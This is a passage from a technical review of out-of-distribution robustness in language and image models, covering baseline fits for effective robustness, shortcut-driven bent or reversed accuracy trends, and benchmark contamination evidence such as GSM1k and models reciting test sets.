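One possible explanation for the zero-shot advantage is that prompted models lack SQuAD-specific skill. Fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model habits that help mainly on SQuAD, such as selecting as much of a phrase as the annotators usually highlighted. Suppose a fine-tuned and a prompted model both score 60 on the OOD tests and would both score 82 on SQuAD, but these habits raise the fine-tuned model's SQuAD score to 90. A baseline through the fine-tuned model with a slope of 1 on the logit scale predicts an OOD score of 43 for the prompted model, so its effective robustness, ρ, is +17. An 8-point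 difference in SQuAD-specific skill would produce this 17-point advantage even though the two models read unfamiliar text equally well.

Another possible cause is that prompted models answer in the wrong format. Wordy answers can raise ρ even though they lower F1 on every dataset. Awadalla and colleagues let prompted models generate up to 20 tokens, which allows such answers. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that more demanding test formats lower scores most for models with fewer parameters or less training. A format problem should therefore be worst for the weaker prompted models.

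Familiarity with a test's format can affect scores as much as many reported advances do. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared language models trained before and after November 2023 on the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks. When they scored each model by which answer text it found most probable, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. When they listed the same answers as options A to D and asked the model to pick one, the newer models scored much higher. The questions were the same, so the gap probably came from practice with multiple-choice tests.

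Format is unlikely to explain the whole advantage in question answering, though. The examples in an in-context prompt show the model how short an answer should be, and models prompted this way were still well above the baseline.

The remaining possibility is that prompted models really generalise better, because fine-tuning weakens the ability to read unfamiliar text. A higher OOD score would be the best evidence for this, since the choice of reference test affects ρ but not the OOD score. So far the evidence is mixed. In the study by Awadalla and colleagues, the best in-context model only matched the best fine-tuned one. GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned T5 in the comparison by Si and colleagues, but it is also a much larger network.

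### Swapping the reference with published scores

The scores Si and colleagues published allow a rough version of the reference swap. T5 was trained on SQuAD, but neither T5 nor GPT-3 was given training examples from the other six datasets in the comparison. Any of those six can therefore serve as a neutral reference test, with the other five as OOD tests.

| Reference test | T5 | GPT-3 | GPT-3's average lead on the remaining OOD tests |
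|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 94.9 | 87.8 | +8.2 |
| DROP | 68.9 | 67.7 | +10.1 |
| DuoRC | 68.9 | 70.5 | +9.5 |
| RelationExtraction | 88.4 | 89.3 | +9.7 |
| TextbookQA | 54.3 | 84.8 | +3.8 |

The two models have nearly equal scores on DROP, DuoRC and RelationExtraction. When one of these is the reference test, GPT-3's lead stays at about 10 points, or 4 to 5 if the average excludes TextbookQA. The lead should have mostly disappeared if GPT-3's high ρ had come only from not being trained on SQuAD.

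The result is the opposite when TextbookQA is the reference test. GPT-3 scores 30.5 points higher than T5 on it, so the baseline predicts a large lead on the other tests too. If the baseline has a slope of 0.5 and T5 lies on it, GPT-3 should average about 85 on those tests. It averages 76.5, so its ρ is about −9. A language model's ρ can therefore change sign with the reference test, as it did for the image models.

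Two models are too few to establish a trend, and T5's poor performance on textbook questions may be specific to that model. But Awadalla and colleagues have released all their evaluation results, so other researchers could replot the results for over 350 models with NewsQA or DuoRC on the horizontal axis without training any models.

### A baseline with few models at low scores

A separate problem with the baseline is that many prompted models score much lower on SQuAD than the fully fine-tuned models used to fit it, so their ρ depends on how well the line extrapolates to lower scores. Changing the reference test would not solve this problem.

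An error in the slope of the baseline fit changes a model's predicted OOD score more when its SQuAD score is further from those of the baseline models. Suppose the baseline models cluster around 88 on SQuAD and 60 on the OOD tests, and the slope is between 0.5 and 0.7. The predicted OOD score is then between 57.9 and 58.5 for a model with 85 on SQuAD, but between 33.4 and 41.0 for a model with 50. For the second model, uncertainty in the slope alone could create or remove a ρ of about 4 points.

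Shi and colleagues reduced this problem by training on fractions of each dataset, which gave them ordinary models with low accuracy. In the question-answering study, the few-shot span-prediction models help in a similar way with the average over all datasets, but not with single datasets such as DROP.

### Practical and causal readings of ρ

Awadalla and colleagues could reply that they define robustness as consistent performance across sources, regardless of what causes it. On this reading, a high ρ means that a model loses less accuracy than usual when the source changes. A company that uses one model to process contracts, emails and product reviews may care about this whatever the reason for it. A model's score on a familiar source is a better guide to its performance elsewhere if it scores 83 on that source and 65 on others than if it scores 94 and 65.

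Interpreted causally, high effective robustness (ρ) means that prompting makes a model better at handling unfamiliar text. This claim matters to a developer deciding whether to stop fine-tuning, but the objection that the reference test set creates the zero-shot advantage applies fully to it. Relative robustness (τ), which compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same network, is a better guide to that decision because ρ can rise without any gain in OOD accuracy.

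The practical reading is also limited, because consistency between SQuAD and 15 other datasets is useful mainly to someone whose data resemble that mixture. A model whose ρ would change sign with a different reference test may not be especially consistent across the sources a particular company uses.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Shi and colleagues left language data to future work, and no one seems to have published an analysis that applies their method to language models. The closest check is in *LLMs on the Line*, which puts loss on FineWeb-Edu text on the horizontal axis even for models trained on other corpora. The paper calls this choice arbitrary and reports that it does not affect the results. But its main result is that different corpora produce different curves, which could remain true even if changing the reference text reversed the order of the curves. In the image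 study, the ImageNet and YFCC models formed separate lines with both reference tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues addressed unequal familiarity with a test by first giving every model the same training. Before this step, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older models with equal pretraining computation, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task-related data, both gaps shrank to half a point. They also recreated the gaps by fine-tuning only some of the older models, then removed the gaps by fine-tuning all the older models.

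*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's training data before testing it there. This raised the average Kendall correlation between model rankings on two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. For NQ-Open, which uses real Google questions, the average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from differences in how well prepared the models were for each benchmark, which suggests that some of the scatter in plots of ID and OOD accuracy does too.

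However, this approach cannot measure the robustness of a zero-shot model, because the model is no longer zero-shot after fine-tuning. It also turns every OOD test into an in-distribution one. Zhang and colleagues present the approach as a measure of a model's potential after adaptation, to be used alongside tests of the model without adaptation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid the need for a training set. They first apply reinforcement learning with a single labelled example, mainly to teach the format, and then with the unlabelled test questions, rewarding the model's most frequent answer. On mathematics benchmarks, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. The gap almost disappeared after all the models went through both stages, although models trained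 on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept an advantage. A low score from an unprepared model can therefore greatly understate its ability. The experiment does not show how much of the gap was due to format alone, because the second stage also adapts the model to the test questions.

### The experiment that is needed

A direct test would use networks whose pretraining text is public. Researchers would prompt each network and also fine-tune copies of it on SQuAD, NewsQA, NaturalQuestions and mixtures of them, with training sets of many sizes. They would then fit the baseline to the fine-tuned copies, using one, two or three of these datasets as reference tests, and measure ρ on datasets that none of the copies had trained on.

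Suppose fine-tuning on a dataset raises a model's score on that dataset by s on the logit scale and leaves its scores on other datasets unchanged. Suppose also that models' scores on all the datasets otherwise rise together at the same rate. With SQuAD as the only reference test, a prompted model will then lie s above the baseline. With k reference tests, and fine-tuned models for each, the regression weights each test by 1/k, and the prompted model lies s/k above the baseline. If s is 0.8 and the prompted model scores 60 on the OOD tests, its ρ is 19.7 points with one reference test, 9.9 with two and 4.9 with four.

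If the measured ρ shrank at about this rate, the advantage would come mostly from using SQuAD as the only reference. If ρ hardly shrank, something else would have to explain the advantage, such as pretraining text that covers the OOD datasets better than the reference datasets.

Fine-tuning could raise a model's SQuAD score relative to its other scores either by adding SQuAD-specific skill or by damaging general reading ability, and adding reference tests would not show which. Comparing the prompted and fine-tuned versions of the same network would help. If fine-tuning raises the SQuAD score and leaves OOD accuracy unchanged, the model has gained a specific skill, but if OOD accuracy falls, it has lost some general ability. Researchers would need to grade answers by meaning as well as by F1 to separate these changes from the effects of answer format.

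## Where the trend bends or reverses, and why a line appears at all

Effective robustness (ρ) means little on data where ordinary models follow no trend. When they do follow one, the reason also matters. A straight line may appear because models learn something about the task that carries over to new data, or because the same shortcut works on both tests. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being part of the task, like the word "cat" in SNLI.

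### Over 3,000 image models

The strongest evidence for the trend comes from images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and their training checkpoints. The models included old methods, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression, as well as modern networks. The table gives the probit-scale fit for some of their distribution shifts.

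| Training data | OOD test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same categories, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos (iWildCam), pretrained models | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
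| Wildlife photos (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The researchers then tried to move models off the CIFAR-10.2 line. They varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested networks after every epoch of training, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the data. Accuracy varied widely, but the models stayed on the line, with an R² of 0.99 each time. The same held for several of the other shifts.

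Older theory gives no reason to expect OOD accuracy to be this predictable. It guarantees only that a model's ID and OOD accuracies differ by at most some measure of distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 75% ID accuracy could score anything from 55% to 95% on the new data. The guarantee makes OOD accuracy predictable only when it is close to ID accuracy, but in these experiments it was often much lower and still predictable.

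### Shifts without a single line

Camelyon17, the set of tissue images from different hospitals, is the clearest exception. Models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it.

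Part of the cause may be that patches from one slide look very similar, so the test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues imitated this in CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with many altered copies of a few. OOD accuracy became much more erratic when they did this to the test set than when they did it to the training set. Whatever the cause, ρ is not useful on Camelyon17, because models with 95% ID accuracy have no typical OOD accuracy to serve as a baseline.

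On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. The strength of weight decay during fine-tuning also affected the relationship. On the satellite images and CIFAR-10.2, pretraining on ImageNet and then fine-tuning only moved models up the existing line. The researchers suggest that this is because ImageNet photographs show objects from many angles. That variety would help with photographs from a wildlife camera in a new position, but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. If so, pretraining produces effective robustness only where the pretraining data vary in the same way as the new source.

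### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues also describe an artificial setting in which a line must appear. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Within each class, x follows a normal distribution with mean μy and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. Its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of the accuracy is θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖), the classifier's signal-to-noise ratio.

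The shift replaces μ and σ with

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

so it rescales the difference between the classes by α, rescales the noise by γ, and moves the class means in a random direction Δ. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so this term is small. With probability 1 − δ, its size is at most (β/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

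With α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the line predicts 81.5% OOD accuracy for a classifier with 90% ID accuracy. With 95% probability, the true OOD accuracy is within about 0.1 points of this prediction in 100,000 dimensions and within about 4 points in 100 dimensions. In simulations, some nonlinear classifiers also followed the line, although the proof does not cover them.

The fit depends on how the shift changes the covariance, meaning how much the data vary in each direction. Suppose one feature has a class mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a class mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier using only the first feature and one using only the second both have 84.1% ID accuracy. If the shift doubles both variances, both classifiers fall to 76.0% and stay on the same line. If the shift instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature,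 the first classifier scores 81.4% and the second 54.0%, so ID accuracy no longer predicts OOD accuracy.

In a test of this idea on CIFAR-10, adding independent noise of equal variance to every pixel gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the images raised R² to 0.93.

### What the Gaussian model leaves unexplained for text

The researchers intended the model as a starting point, and it explains only part of what happens with text. Its line has no intercept, because a classifier that guesses at random on one test also guesses at random on the other. The leaderboard models' trend on Amazon reviews had a probit slope of 0.95. With that slope and no intercept, BERT-Large's score of 92.7 on SQuAD would predict 91.6 on Amazon, but it scored 80.8. The intercept, which the researchers' model lacks, therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop.

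The model also doesn't help predict the slope for a new pair of datasets, because nobody knows what α and γ would be for a shift from, say, encyclopedia articles to product reviews. A two-class problem is also only distantly analogous to question answering, which involves choosing words from a passage and is scored with F1, a metric that gives partial credit.

For pretrained language models, the most important assumption is that the classifier contains no information about Δ. A model pretrained on product reviews may well have learned something about the shift to reviews, and Miller and colleagues note that such a model could lie above the line. Yet pretraining added little to the leaderboard models' ρ. Either their pretraining text contained little that helped with the new passages in particular, or what it contained helped just as much on SQuAD. The theory does not distinguish between these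 possibilities.

This explanation for the line predicts that the trend can break down when an adversary who knows the tested models chooses the shift. Several popular language datasets come close to this case, because their creators asked people to write examples that fool an existing model.

### Bent and V-shaped trends in text

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, found three shapes of trend in a benchmark called BOSS. It has five tasks (sentiment, toxic comments, language inference, question answering and recognising names), each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. They wanted harder tests than earlier studies had used. By their measure of similarity in meaning, for example, the popular pair of SST and IMDb scored 85 out of 100, close to the most similar pair of sentiment datasets they examined. (Even that pair had given Liu and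 colleagues an exception, for larger BERT models.)

To choose the sentiment tests, they trained T5-Large on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%, and tried it on other datasets:

| Dataset | Similarity to Amazon reviews | T5-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 49 | 89.3 |
| SST, sentences from film reviews | 34 | 75.2 |
| SemEval, tweets | 25 | 49.9 |
| DynaSent, partly written to fool models | 57 | 47.4 |

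They kept the last three. DynaSent is the most similar in meaning to the training data but also the hardest, so this similarity poorly predicts how much accuracy a model will lose.

They then varied model size, training steps, and the number of training examples and trainable parameters. On sentiment, name recognition and most of the toxicity tests, OOD scores rose in a straight line with ID scores. On question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and faster after a turning point, much as Awadalla and colleagues had seen on DROP. When models were trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, a language-inference dataset written to fool models, OOD accuracy followed a V shape, first falling and then recovering as ID accuracy rose.

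The bend in the question-answering plots may come partly from their axes, which show raw scores. A straight line on the logit scale, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2, turns ID scores of 50, 80 and 90 into OOD scores of 12, 35 and 55. The same line curves upward on raw axes, where the last 10 ID points bring almost as much OOD improvement as the previous 30.

Rescaling cannot straighten a V, however, because it never changes the order of the scores. The V does cover a narrow range, with ANLI accuracies of roughly 28% to 38%, where guessing gives about 33%. Models that score below guessing are probably relying on a shortcut that works on MultiNLI but that ANLI's writers exploited to make models answer wrongly. On this reading, training first strengthens the shortcut and only later teaches the model enough to answer some of the questions properly. In the falling part of the V, a baseline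 would predict lower OOD accuracy for a model with higher ID accuracy, so a model could have a positive ρ just because its OOD accuracy stayed the same as its ID accuracy rose.

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned smaller models with prompted large ones, including LLaMA and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, which are now very old. Given enough training data, the fine-tuned models did clearly better on the ID tests, while the large models with in-context learning did better on the OOD tests. Five training methods meant to increase robustness gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Both results agree with those from question answering, and the model comparison extends the pattern to other tasks.

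But the benchmark's design favours prompting. The researchers preferred OOD datasets on which a fine-tuned model did especially badly, and they didn't apply the same filter to prompted models. If they had instead chosen the datasets on which GPT-3.5 did worst, the fine-tuned models would probably have looked better. GPT-3 also generated the text of two of the OOD datasets, WANLI and ToxiGen, which may make them more familiar to later OpenAI models. The comparison is good evidence that prompted models can outperform fine-tuned ones on hard OOD data, but poor evidence of how large their advantage is on a typical shift.

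### How a shortcut bends the trend

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, produced bent trends deliberately. They studied subpopulation shifts, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. In one example, most of the cats in the training images are indoors and most of the dogs are outdoors, so the background is a useful shortcut. It fails for the minority of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. The majority made up 90% of the training data and 50% of the OOD test, which gives

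ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Three hypothetical models show what happens when a model comes to rely on the background and later learns to recognise the animals:

| Model | Majority | Minority | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80 | 50 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Relies on the background | 90 | 40 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
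| Recognises the animals better | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 77.5 |

In-distribution accuracy rises by 8 points between the first two models, but out-of-distribution accuracy does not improve, because the second model gains accuracy on the majority by losing accuracy on the minority.

The researchers trained 500 models for each of six image datasets and found a similar curve in each, which they call a moon shape. It was pronounced in the three datasets with a shortcut and slight in the three where some groups were merely rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the shortcut in the training data bent the curve more. The curve appeared in both pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch.

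Mathematically, accuracies do not have to follow the curve. Choosing at random between the weak model and the best one for each image, and using the best one two-thirds of the time, would give 90% accuracy on the majority and about 57% on the minority, much better than the middle model's 40%. Trained models could in principle fall anywhere between the curve and the straight line, but they all stayed close to the curve.

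Such shortcuts also undermine the method of estimating OOD accuracy from how often models agree. Liang and colleagues found that the method systematically overestimated accuracy, presumably because models that share a shortcut also share the mistakes it causes.

### How wrong labels can reverse the trend

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trend that slopes downwards throughout, so that the models with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy. The cause is a combination of wrong labels in the training data and irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise them.

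If a picture of a dog is mislabelled as a cat, a model that trains until it fits every example has to rely on something peculiar to that picture, such as a mark in the corner, because nothing about the dog explains the label. These peculiarities do little harm on ID data, where they vary at random and their effects mostly cancel out. But if a new source changes many of them in a consistent way, the effects add up. A strong shortcut can increase the harm by drawing the model away from the more complex real signal, so that more of the data acts as irrelevant features.

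Suppose a classifier adds one real signal, which is +1 or −1 depending on the correct label, to some irrelevant features, each weighted 0.1. On ID data, each irrelevant feature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In the new source, their mean drops to −0.5.

| Training data | Weight of the signal | Irrelevant features used | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with wrong labels | 0.6 | 9 | 97.7 | 84.6 |
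| Large, with wrong labels | 1.5 | 36 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Large, with few wrong labels | 1.5 | 9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With more data, the model gives more weight to the signal, which raises ID accuracy. But a larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels also has more wrong labels to memorise. In the second row, the irrelevant features lower every score by 36 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.8 on the new data. This is more than the signal's 1.5, so most positive examples get negative scores.

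Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let n be the number of irrelevant features in use, with weights between τ and M in size. Let g be the average amount by which the shift pushes against those weights, s the spread of the shift, and C the highest score the model gives to any example. If C is no more than τgn, an example that the model classified as positive will change to negative with a probability of at least

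1 − e^(−G), where G = n(τg − C/n)² / (2s²M²)

The total push grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, n, while its random variation grows only with the square root of n, so the error becomes almost certain when n is large enough. For τ = M = 0.1, g = s = 0.5 and C = 1, the formula gives an error probability of at least 39% with 25 irrelevant features and at least 99% with 40.

The reversal also depends on the direction of the shift. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, the reversal was strongest when the shift pointed directly opposite to the model's weights, and it changed to an ordinary rising trend as the shift became perpendicular to them.

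The researchers also trained over 400 networks on satellite images after tying the correct label to the region and adding a large amount of label noise. Networks that fitted all the noisy labels showed the downward trend. The trend was upward with clean labels, even though the shortcut was still there, and less clearly upward when training on noisy labels stopped before the networks had memorised them all.

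That last result limits what the paper implies for language models. Awadalla and colleagues trained their fully fine-tuned models for only two passes through SQuAD, which is probably too little to memorise most of its wrong answers. A reversal is more plausible when a model trains on a small, noisy dataset until it makes no training errors. All the experiments used images or artificial data, so nobody has shown this mechanism at work in text.

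### Whether a benchmark with a clean line can detect shortcuts

The satellite networks trained on clean labels followed a rising trend even though their training data had a built-in shortcut, so a rising trend may not mean that models avoid shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and prove that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show a line, so they argue that these datasets cannot test for shortcuts.

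An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition more simply. The correlation between the shortcut and the label must reverse in the new data, or at least become much weaker relative to the noise. If the shortcut still works, a model that uses it will do well both in and out of distribution, so avoiding it brings no advantage.

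Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients in its data already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis to treat the condition. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose X-rays were also taken after treatment, but it would miss the patients who still need a diagnosis.

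The word-overlap shortcut in language inference is similar because it usually works on both SNLI and MultiNLI. Suppose one model uses this shortcut, another uses the meaning of the sentences, and both score 85% on SNLI and 78% on MultiNLI. They occupy the same point on the plot and have the same ρ. Only a test like HANS, where the shortcut often fails, would distinguish them.

The argument works in only one direction, because a missing line does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. On Camelyon17, for example, near-duplicate images may explain much of the scatter. Calling a benchmark "misspecified" is also fair only if its purpose is to detect shortcuts. Amazon reviews are still a good test of how well a SQuAD model will answer questions about such reviews.

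### Averages that hide failing groups

Averaging over a benchmark can also hide examples on which the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of OOD tests on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They recorded which examples each of several hundred to several thousand models got right, then used an algorithm called OODSelect to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ID accuracy. They checked each subset on models not used in the search.

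| OOD test | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife photos) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 |

On the full set of X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was +0.86. On a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, it was −0.60. CivilComments is the only text dataset, and the 710 models tested on it ranged from BERT to GPT-2. Nearly half of its comments belonged to a subset on which models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

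An algorithm that searches for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the result has to be compared with controls. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, which suggests that OODSelect had found more than difficult or mislabelled examples. The negative correlation was weaker but still present when the subset was selected using one family of networks and tested on another. The subset also had nearly the same share of healthy X-rays as the full set (39% versus 38%), which matters because a subset consisting mostly of one class could reverse the correlation just because some models predict that class less often.

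The cause of the models' errors on these examples is harder to identify. The X-ray subset had more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, but most datasets lack such information, and asking AI models to describe what the selected images had in common gave inconsistent results. Reliance on a shortcut probably explains the reversals, though the experiment does not identify one.

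For zero-shot vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP, ID accuracy still correlated positively with accuracy on the selected examples on every image dataset, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This is consistent with zero-shot models not having learned the shortcuts in the ID training data. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call it robustness, because the models had not been trained specifically on either set of examples, or may have seen both in pretraining.

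Some researchers would object that a correlation is not spurious if it holds on average in new data. That is reasonable for a user who cares only about average accuracy, but a model with higher average accuracy can still make more mistakes on a particular group of patients.

Average OOD accuracy can hide a reversal at any value of ρ. Suppose an OOD test has two equal halves, and the shortcut works on only one of them. As ordinary models go from 80% to 90% ID accuracy, they improve from 60% to 90% on that half and fall from 60% to 50% on the other. Their average rises from 60% to 70%, so the baseline at 90% ID accuracy is 70%. A new model with 90% ID accuracy that scores 98% and 50% on the two halves averages 74%, so its ρ is +4. All of that gain comes from the half where the shortcut works, and the new model does no better than the ordinary models on the other half.

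The high ρ of prompted models is therefore not evidence that they have stopped using shortcuts. Testing this requires comparing prompted and fine-tuned models on examples where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS provides such examples for word overlap, and Mosbach and colleagues found that prompted OPT models usually did no better on them than fine-tuned models of the same size.

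## Current language models on newly written test questions

Researchers need to know what data a model was trained on to measure its effective robustness (ρ) as the earlier studies did, but developers of current models rarely disclose this. The training data include much of the public web, where many test questions and answers are posted, so researchers can't be certain that any public test is out-of-distribution. Developers also train each model on many kinds of task instead of fine-tuning it on a single dataset, so no test is clearly in-distribution.

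The nearest substitute is to plot scores on a public test against scores on a new version of it. Miller and colleagues did this with SQuAD and found little sign of overfitting. But SQuAD's test set was secret, while a current model may have trained on every question and answer in a public test.

### A new version of GSM8K

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, consists of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one requiring a set number of steps, without using a language model. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded problems on which the answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because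 large numbers are harder for models. This left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

The two tests seem closely matched. When annotators tried to pick out the one new problem in a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. A check with older language models was less informative. GPT-2 XL, which predates GSM8K, scored 0.9% on the old test and 0.7% on the new one, but a model this weak would score near zero on both even if one were harder.

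The researchers tested 63 models from 2024 or earlier, all now outdated. Accuracy was 2.1 points lower on the new problems on average, and the largest drop was 8.0 points. Many models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both tests.

The study compares each model with a diagonal line of equal scores, so it measures raw drops. But its published scores are enough to fit a baseline. For the 28 models that score at least 70% on GSM8K, a regression on the logit scale gives a slope of 1.01 and an intercept of −0.09.

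| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Baseline predicts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 81.4 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 73.6 | −4.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | 86.0 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | 92.6 | +0.3 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | 84.3 | +1.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | 78.8 | +3.6 |

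The fitted line is close to the diagonal, so the two methods rank these models in almost the same order, though differences of less than about 3 points could be due to chance. The methods handle contamination differently. If every model had memorised the same share of the GSM8K answers it would otherwise get wrong, all the models would be less accurate on the new questions, the baseline would fall with them, and ρ would be close to zero for every model. A model that had not seen the test would then have a positive ρ only because the others had seen it.

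A raw change in accuracy between two sets of questions can reflect a difference in difficulty rather than overfitting. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 68.3% on the 30 public questions and 72.0% on the 112 hidden ones. Contamination would have raised the public score, so the hidden questions are probably easier. A baseline fitted to predict hidden accuracy from public accuracy would account for that difference.

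### Why the strongest models dropped so little

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either reason well enough to solve new problems even after seeing the test, or come from developers who filter their data more carefully. They favour the first explanation because Mistral Large's accuracy did not drop, while they report that every other Mistral model's did. Their results weaken this argument slightly, since Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 lost only 0.9 points.

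Memorised answers also raise a strong model's score less, because it could already solve most of those problems. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of new problems and has memorised the answers to a random share *m* of the old ones. It will score a + m(1 − a) on the old test, so its drop on the new test is m(1 − a). Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and 50.4% on GSM1k, which would mean it had memorised about an eighth of the answers. If GPT-4o had memorised the same share, its score would drop by only 0.9 points, too little to detect with 1,205 problems. The small drops of the best models show that contamination hardly inflated their scores, but their training data may still have contained test problems.

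### Evidence of memorisation

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data. Across models, the probability assigned to the GSM8K test had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in accuracy on newly written questions, so memorisation seems to explain part of the overfitting.

Several models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops in accuracy but gave the test a fairly low probability. It was trained with a reward model that judges individual steps of a solution, which may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the questions. The Llemma models gave the test a high probability, but their accuracy hardly dropped. Their training data are public and contain a few GSM8K examples, so a little contamination does not always inflate a score noticeably. Developers can also overfit to a benchmark when none of its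 questions leak into the training data, by collecting similar training data or choosing the version of a model that scores best.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides more direct evidence of contamination. It gave four base models (pretrained models not yet turned into assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It even copied a spelling mistake in one of the HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval. These are minimum figures, because the researchers counted only complete matches and a model can remember an answer without reciting the question.

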